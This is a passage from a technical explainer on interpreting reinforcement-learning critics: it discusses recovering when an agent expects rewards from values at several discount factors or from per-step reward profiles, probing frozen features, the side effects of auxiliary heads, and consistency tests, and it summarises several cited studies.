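Predicting events can distinguish some futures that look the same at every discount factor. In Crafter, separate profiles for diamonds and saplings would show which of them the agent expects, even though both are worth 1. Events that can happen only once are especially informative, because their probabilities at different steps add up to the chance that they happen at all. For example, if the engineer knows that future F's reward can come only once, probabilities of one half at steps 1 and 20 mean that it is certain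 to come.

The method can also split a summed reward into its parts. In Crafter, the critic normally receives the rewards for achievements and health as a single number, so a larger gain from an achievement can hide a loss of health. Separate profiles for the two would show that loss.

The engineer must choose the events before training, so a list of expected achievements would not include a scoring bug that nobody had noticed. But if the profiles for all known sources of reward added up to less than the total, the gap would at least show that something was missing. All of this also applies to discounted prediction, because an engineer could train heads with different discount factors on the same events.

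The method also learns profiles for actions that the policy would not normally choose. A user can therefore ask what would happen if the agent took another action now and then returned to its policy, and compare the two profiles step by step without running a simulator.

Ruggeri and colleagues tested their method in Taxi, predicting 30 steps ahead. The mean squared errors were small, but the largest individual errors ranged from about 0.12 to 0.78. An error of 0.78 in an event's probability could make an unlikely event look almost certain. The explanation of a particular decision can therefore be wrong even when the average error is low.

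### Cost, resolution and errors

The number of outputs matters most in long tasks. For a task of 1,000 steps, the options include:

| Readout | Outputs per action | What it shows about timing |
|---|---|---|
| One output per step | 1,000 | The expected reward at every step |
| One output per 25 steps | 40 | A discounted total for each block of 25 steps |
| 40 single steps and a remainder | 41 | The first 40 steps exactly, then one total |
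| Two discount factors | 2 | One average delay |

In a neural network, the extra outputs can share all the other layers, so a thousand of them may be practical. De Asis and colleagues also reduce computation by learning only every n-th horizon, using n real rewards at a time. For a horizon of 100 steps and n = 10, this takes 19 operations per step instead of 100, but it predicts only the total reward for each block of ten steps. This reduction requires approximations when the agent has to find the best action for each horizon separately.

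A profile with one output for each of the next 40 steps can distinguish a reward at step 39 from one at step 40 as directly as it can distinguish step 1 from step 2. Multiple discount factors give less detail about distant rewards, because low factors give those rewards almost no weight and high factors give nearly the same weight to rewards one step apart. But a head with a discount factor of 0.99 still responds to a reward at step 500 and can help estimate its delay roughly, whereas the 40-step profile includes that reward only in its remainder.

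If one output in a profile is wrong, the engineer gets the wrong reward for only that step, whereas an error in one of several discounted values can change the whole reconstruction. For example, rounding moved F's late reward from step 20 to step 31.

However, direct prediction has its own sources of error. Each output is trained on a neighbouring one in the next state, so mistakes about near rewards spread to predictions of later ones. Dividing out the discount also magnifies errors at late steps. At step 40, an output error of 0.01 changes the expected reward by 0.015 when γ = 0.99 and by 0.68 when γ = 0.9. Subtracting fixed-horizon values combines the errors of two estimates, unless they cancel.

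If the task is short enough for one output per step, direct prediction is the better choice. The engineer can compute the value at any discount factor by reweighting the profile's entries, while recovering a profile from values requires the unstable inversion described earlier. In longer tasks, the engineer could combine the two approaches, for example by adding a second remainder with a discount factor of 0.98 to a 40-step profile. This remainder would be 0.364 for a reward of 1 at step 50 and 0.132 for a reward of 2.73 at step 150, so it would distinguish two futures for which the original remainder is 0.605.

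### Can people read the profile?

Lists of rewards by step had modest results in their only user study, although they look easier to understand than sets of discounted values. In a study of explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pacman agents with different goals. One agent earned 1 for each dot it ate, another earned 1 for each energy pill or ghost, a third earned 0.5 for each step it survived, and the last lost 0.5 for each step it survived. They showed 100 people a game state with an explanation of an agent's decision and asked which goal the agent had.

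Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The explanations did as follows:

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent's past behaviour in a similar state | 53.0% |
| Chart of the next 40 expected rewards, with a written summary | 34.9% |
| Description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The result for the charts came mostly from the agent that was trying to lose a life. Participants identified it 50.5% of the time, but were close to guessing for the other three. The researchers attribute this to it being the only agent that expected negative rewards. The engineer could have learned as much from an ordinary critic, whose value would be negative for this agent and positive for the others.

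If the predictions were accurate, the charts contained enough information to tell the other goals apart. According to Towers, the dot-eating agent got a reward every two or three steps, the agent that hunted pills and ghosts got one every 20 to 30 steps, and the agent whose goal was survival got half a point at every step. But 61 of the 100 participants had no experience with AI, and they rated the charts lowest for ease of use and understanding. Someone who debugs agents for a living might do much better. A readout with several discount factors, which the study didn't include, would probably have been even harder for these participants, because they would have had to infer a delay from the ratio of two values.

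There is little other research on this question. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found 31 works that explain an agent's actions by their expected outcomes, fewer than for any other way of explaining actions, and only 10 of them deal with rewards. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system in which language models answer questions about an agent, runs a simulator to break Q-values down by time, without retraining the agent. Its answers may therefore differ from what the critic learned to predict.

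### The averages remain

A more detailed profile still consists of averages. The drone's critic predicts the same list for a chest that always contains 4 and one that contains 8 half the time, just as the two have the same value at every discount factor. Towers suggests predicting a probability distribution for the reward at each step instead of its average. This would distinguish the two chests, and the engineer could read the agent's confidence without clipping the rewards. It would still not distinguish F from the future that gives both rewards or neither, because the two differ only in how their rewards are linked.

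## Do the added readouts show what the critic itself expects?

An ordinary critic has one output, so an engineer who wants values at other discount factors has to add heads. Suppose the critic gives a state a value of 0.81 at γ = 0.9, and a new head gives it 0.25 at γ = 0.5. From these two values, the two-factor formula gives a reward of 1 at step 2. Even if that result is correct, it may be only the new head's prediction, not the critic's.

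An accurate readout doesn't show what future the critic predicts, what its network represents, or what the agent acts on, because a separate program that had watched the agent for long enough could make the same prediction. These three questions are easy to confuse. The critic may have arrived at 0.81 by learning about a reward of 1 at step 2, or by learning about something else with the same value. Its hidden layers might contain the delay even if its output doesn't depend on the delay. The agent may act only on the 0.81.

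How much a new head reveals about the critic depends on whether the engineer attaches it to a finished network, trains it with the critic from the start, or retrains an existing agent with it.

### Heads on frozen features

The last hidden layer of a critic's network turns each state into a list of numbers, called features, and the critic's output is usually a weighted sum of them. An engineer can freeze the network and fit a second weighted sum of the same features to predict the return at another discount factor. This second sum, called a probe, can't affect the agent because everything the agent uses stays the same.

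A successful probe shows that the features contain enough information to predict the return, but the critic may not use that information. Suppose one feature reflects the distance to the nearest diamond and another reflects the agent's health. The critic's output may depend almost entirely on health, while a probe learns to predict the delay accurately from the distance.

A probe trained on returns from real runs learns what really happens. If the critic expects a reward too soon, a probe with good enough features will correct that mistake instead of revealing it.

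Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, probed vision-language-action (VLA) models that nobody had trained to predict success. These models control a robot from camera images and a written instruction, and they learn by imitating recorded actions. The researchers collected 1,400 successful and failed runs on LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks such as pushing a plate or opening a drawer. For each frame of a successful run, the probe's target was 0.99 to the power of the number of steps left, and for failed runs it was 0.

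The table gives the share of the variation in these targets that the probes explained (R²). A perfect probe would score 1, and one that always guessed the average would score 0.

| Source of the features | New runs of familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, a robot model | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Pi0.5, a robot model | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2, an image model | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP, a model of images and text | 0.67 | 0.51 |
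| Random projection, with no training | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Pi0, a robot model | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| The robot's own position sensors | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Progress through the run | 0.03 | 0.03 |

DINOv2 and CLIP are general-purpose models that were not trained to control robots, yet their features predicted a robot's success almost as well as those of the best robot models. Even a random projection gave an R² of 0.39 on unfamiliar tasks. A probe can therefore predict success from the features of a network that does not itself predict anything about the robot.

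Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the probe was merely recognizing the task or the time elapsed. They compared pairs of frames from the same task and step whose targets differed by at least 0.2. A probe on Pi0.5 gave the higher score to the frame with the higher target in 94% of 4,605 pairs, compared with 50% when they shuffled the labels. This rules out both explanations, but it doesn't show that Pi0.5 expects success, since a probe on an image model might also pass this test.

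Other results suggest that the probes don't measure a general expectation of success. When the researchers changed the instruction but kept the image, one probe on Pi0.5 scored the original instruction higher in only 53.7% of pairs. On another benchmark, RobotWin, Pi0.5's image features gave an R² of 0.87 on new runs of familiar tasks but −0.85 on unfamiliar ones, which is much worse than guessing the average.

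The probe's output is also a single discounted value, so it mixes the chance of success with the delay. A second probe, trained on undiscounted success, could separate the two. Both probes' outputs would reflect the policies that produced the recorded runs.

### Heads trained with the critic

If the engineer trains the new heads together with the critic from the start, their errors normally also adjust the shared layers, which changes the features the critic uses. The readouts then come from a different critic than the one the engineer would have trained without the heads.

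Fedus and colleagues found early evidence that this can make a large difference. They added heads to Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, so that it learned values at ten discount factors up to 0.99. The agent beat the original Rainbow in 14 of 19 Atari games when it combined these values to discount hyperbolically. It did about as well when it acted only on the values at the largest discount factor, so the improvement seems to have come from learning the extra values rather than from acting on them.

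Across all 60 games, the version that acted on a single discount factor scored higher than Rainbow in 39, lower in 18 and the same in three. Some of the differences were large, with the average score rising from 11,792 to 64,985 in Seaquest and falling from 21,591 to 889 in Private Eye. With three runs per game, chance may explain part of this. Still, adding heads to find out why an agent behaves as it does could change its behavior.

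The extra heads also affected which experience the agent learned from. Rainbow replays stored moves more often if they produced large temporal-difference errors, and Fedus and colleagues averaged these errors over all the heads. In a test on ten games, this averaging seemed to hurt the agent in four. Choosing which moves to replay by the error at the largest discount factor alone looked better in preliminary runs. It would also suit an engineer who wants to change the original critic as little as possible.

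The theoretical analysis in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) suggests that adding heads doesn't always help. Under its assumptions, as the number of heads grows without limit, the features develop as if the network were learning the average of all the heads' tasks, so extra discount factors bring no benefit over a single task. But features that suit an average of several discount factors can differ from those that suit only the critic's own, so the extra heads may change the critic without improving it.

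The engineer can avoid these changes by letting the new heads read the shared layers but preventing their errors from adjusting those layers. The heads are then probes that learn alongside the critic, from the same experience. If that experience was unrepresentative, as in the blackjack example, they will probably learn the same false expectations. Yau and colleagues' belief maps also record expectations as they form. However, each new head has its own output weights, so it may still use information that the critic ignores.

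### Retraining an existing agent

If the agent already exists, the engineer can train a new version with more outputs, as Towers and colleagues did with their Atari agents. A similar score doesn't show that the new agent has the same expectations, since two agents can score equally well in different ways. A better test is to compare the original and new agents on the same states, checking both their actions and their value estimates at the original discount factor.

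Close agreement on ordinary states may not extend to the state the engineer wants to understand. If the original critic overvalued that state because of a few unusual runs early in training, the new agent, which had different experience, may value it correctly. Its extra heads will then predict the future accurately but won't explain the original critic's mistake.

### Which policy does each head follow?

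The two-factor formula requires values of the same policy, so the engineer has to check which next action each head uses in its update. Fedus and colleagues don't specify this. In *The Value-Improvement Path* (2020), some of the extra heads are trained to estimate the values of policies that the agent followed earlier in training, even though all the extra heads share a hidden layer with the main head.

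In *Q(γ_H)* (Albelaihi and Altahhan, 2026), each head uses the action with the highest value in its own estimates, and the heads affect one another only through the agent's behaviour. The agent chooses actions using a weighted average of the heads' values, with more weight on heads with low discount factors when the actions look about equally good and on heads with high ones when one action stands out. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, this agent needed 6% fewer steps over the whole of training than the best agent with a single discount factor. But the ratio of two heads' values would not give a reliable delay, because the heads may be estimating the values of different policies.

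Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, train every head on the policy that the agent actually follows. For a head with discount factor γᵢ, the target is

r + γᵢ Σ π(a′|s′)Qᵢ(s′, a′)

where π(a′|s′) is the probability that the agent will choose action a′ in the next state. The sum is the head's average value over those choices. Once learning has finished, all the heads value the same future, so an engineer can compare them. The agent stores each head's values in a separate table, so the heads can't influence one another through shared features.

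The agent chooses actions using a weighted sum of ten heads, and a small network learns the weights for each state. The researchers gave the agent three tasks in a row, each worth up to 40 points: collecting scattered rewards, reaching a goal among lava cells, and collecting a jackpot before it disappeared and then smaller rewards. It scored between 36 and 40 in all ten runs. In five runs of the third task, the network gave the most weight to discount factors that did worse when used alone, but the agent still collected the jackpot every time. The weights are therefore a poor guide to how far ahead a task requires the agent to look.

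They also don't fully show which head determines a choice. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to heads at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 and chooses between future A (1 at step 2) and future B (2.323 at step 10). The head at 0.9 values both at 0.81. The head at 0.5 values A at 0.25 and B at almost nothing, so it alone decides the choice. To find out how much each head contributes to a choice, the engineer has to multiply its weight by the difference between its values for the two actions.

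### Does timing affect the agent's choices?

In most agents, the extra heads don't directly influence actions. Ali, Nafi and colleagues, for example, built an agent that learns values over many horizons but can use either exponential or hyperbolic discounting to guide its actions. The heads alone don't show which one it uses, so an engineer has to look it up.

Methods such as PPO train the policy to favour actions with a high advantage, which in its simplest form is the temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s). Suppose one action leads to a state with future A and another to a state with future B, and neither action earns an immediate reward. At γ = 0.9, both have an advantage of 0.729 − V(s), so training treats them alike, although one reward comes eight steps later than the other.

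If the critic wrongly expects B's reward at step 5, its value for B rises from 0.81 to 1.37 and the advantage rises by 0.51, which makes the policy more likely to choose B. But a mistake about size, such as expecting a reward of 3.93 at step 10, would have the same effect. The policy never receives the critic's expected delay as a separate signal.

Information about timing could also reach the policy through hidden layers it shares with the critic, because features that help the critic predict delays would be available to the policy too. The policy may also compute a delay directly from the state, for example from a countdown on the screen. In both cases, the advantage still determines whether training reinforces the use of this information. If the two networks are separate, a trained PPO policy doesn't use the critic, so readouts from the critic can help explain how the policy learned but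 not what it is computing now.

An engineer could test the shared layers by changing the expected delay while keeping the critic's value fixed. Suppose two units in the last shared layer have activities h₁ and h₂, and the heads compute

V at γ = 0.99: h₁ + h₂

V at γ = 0.95: h₁ + 0.2h₂

With h₁ = 0.3 and h₂ = 0.6, the critic's value is 0.90, the value at 0.95 is 0.42, and the two-factor formula gives a delay of 18.5 steps. If the engineer sets h₁ to 0.5 and h₂ to 0.4, the critic's value is still 0.90, but the value at 0.95 rises to 0.58 and the delay falls to about 10.7 steps. The engineer then checks whether the policy's action probabilities have changed.

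If the action probabilities have changed, the policy uses something in these units other than the critic's value. To show that this is timing, the engineer has to compare the result with the effect of equally large changes to units that neither head uses. The new activities should also be within the range that real states produce, since a network may react unpredictably to activity outside it. If the probabilities stay the same, the policy doesn't depend on this information in that state, although it may have its own estimate of the delay elsewhere in the network.

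Zhang and colleagues did a different experiment, in which they used a probe to choose actions for Pi0.5. The model proposed 16 short action sequences, and the researchers tried each one in a simulator before selecting one. These are the success rates for three tasks:

| Task | Pi0.5's usual choice | Random choice among the 16 | Choice with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the plate | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
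| Wine rack | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Open the middle drawer | 38.7% | 37.3% | 39.3% |

The results show that a selector based partly on the probe can improve the robot's choices, but not that Pi0.5 itself uses the same information. They also don't show how much the probe contributed, because the selector used both the probe and the simulator's results, while the random choice used neither. If any sequences completed the task in the simulator, the selector considered only those. Otherwise it combined the probe's score with the simulator's reward.

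### Checking a set of values

An engineer can test whether new heads are likely to reflect the critic by training one of them at the critic's discount factor. If the critic uses γ = 0.99, the new head at 0.99 should match its output, particularly in the states the engineer wants to explain. If the two differ, the other new heads probably don't describe the critic's expectation either. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the outputs can match even when the critic expects a large late reward and the head expects a small early one.

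A head at γ = 0 is also easy to check, because its value should equal the average reward for the next action, which the engineer can measure.

The values at different discount factors should also fit together. If the expected reward at step t is eₜ and none of these rewards is negative, then neither the slope of the value curve nor the rate at which the slope changes can be negative:

V′(γ) = Σ t · eₜγᵗ⁻¹ ≥ 0

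V″(γ) = Σ t(t − 1) · eₜγᵗ⁻² ≥ 0

If rewards are non-negative, the value must rise with γ, or stay level if all the reward comes immediately. The curve must also be convex, so its slope can't decrease as γ increases. Suppose three heads with γ = 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 give values of 0.10, 0.58 and 0.90. The average slope falls from 0.48/0.05 = 9.6 to 0.32/0.04 = 8.0. No sequence of non-negative rewards could produce these values, so at least one head is wrong.

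The delays from neighbouring pairs provide a stricter test than convexity, because without negative rewards the mean arrival time can't fall as γ rises. If the first value were 0.25 instead of 0.10, the slopes would be 6.6 and 8.0, and the curve would pass the convexity test. But the delay given by the two-factor formula would still fall, from 15.6 steps for the first pair to 10.7 for the second.

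These tests don't apply if the agent can lose reward. In one of Samiei and colleagues' examples, one path gives nothing at first, then a gain of 50, then a loss of 50. Its value is 50γ − 50γ², which rises to 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and falls to 0 at γ = 1. The other path gives 10 at once, so an agent with perfect values prefers the path with the loss only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72.

The tests also can't show whether the heads' values all describe the same policy. If each head maximizes separately, a perfect head's value is the highest that any policy can achieve at that discount factor. With non-negative rewards, each policy's value is a rising, convex function of the discount factor, and so is the maximum over policies. The delays from neighbouring pairs still rise or stay the same. The values would pass every test even if each described a different policy, so the engineer has to check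 the update rule.

### Diagnosing a value that is too high

Suppose simulations show that an agent always gets a single reward of 1 at step 51. At γ = 0.99, the state is worth 0.60, but the critic gives it 0.90. A new head at γ = 0.95 can help the engineer to find out why:

| Possible explanation | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.95 | Delay from the formula | p · m from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
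| No mistake | 0.60 | 0.07 | 51 | 1.0 |
| The critic expects the reward too soon | 0.90 | 0.58 | 10.5 | 1.0 |
| The critic expects too much reward | 0.90 | 0.11 | 51 | 1.5 |
| The critic also expects a reward of 0.30 at once | 0.90 | 0.37 | 21 | 1.1 |
| The new head doesn't share the critic's mistake | 0.90 | 0.07 | 61 | 1.7 |

If the head at 0.95 gives 0.58, the expected reward is right but the delay is about 40 steps too short. The critic may be confusing this state with a similar one much closer to the reward. If the head gives 0.11, the delay is right but the expected reward is 50% too large. The critic could be expecting a certain 1.5 or an even chance of 3, and adding more discount factors won't show which.

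An intermediate value is harder to interpret. A value of 0.37 could mean that the critic expects a single reward of about 1.1 at step 21, or the real reward at step 51 plus an imaginary reward of 0.30 right away. A third head at γ = 0.9 would give about 0.12 in the first case and 0.31 in the second.

The last row is an example in which the engineer trains the new head on real runs. The head correctly learns that the state is worth 0.07 at γ = 0.95, but the critic's value is still 0.90. Combining the two values gives a reward of 1.7 at step 61, which neither the critic nor the new head predicts. A second new head at the critic's own discount factor would reveal the problem, because it would give 0.60 instead of the critic's 0.90.

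The engineer can then check the diagnosis by following the original critic's value during a run. If the value represents a reward of 1.5 at step 51, it should grow by about 1% per step and reach 1.5 just before the reward. If it represents a reward of 1 after about ten steps, it should climb towards 1 and then drop when the reward doesn't arrive. It may drop earlier if the agent can see on the way that the reward is still far off.
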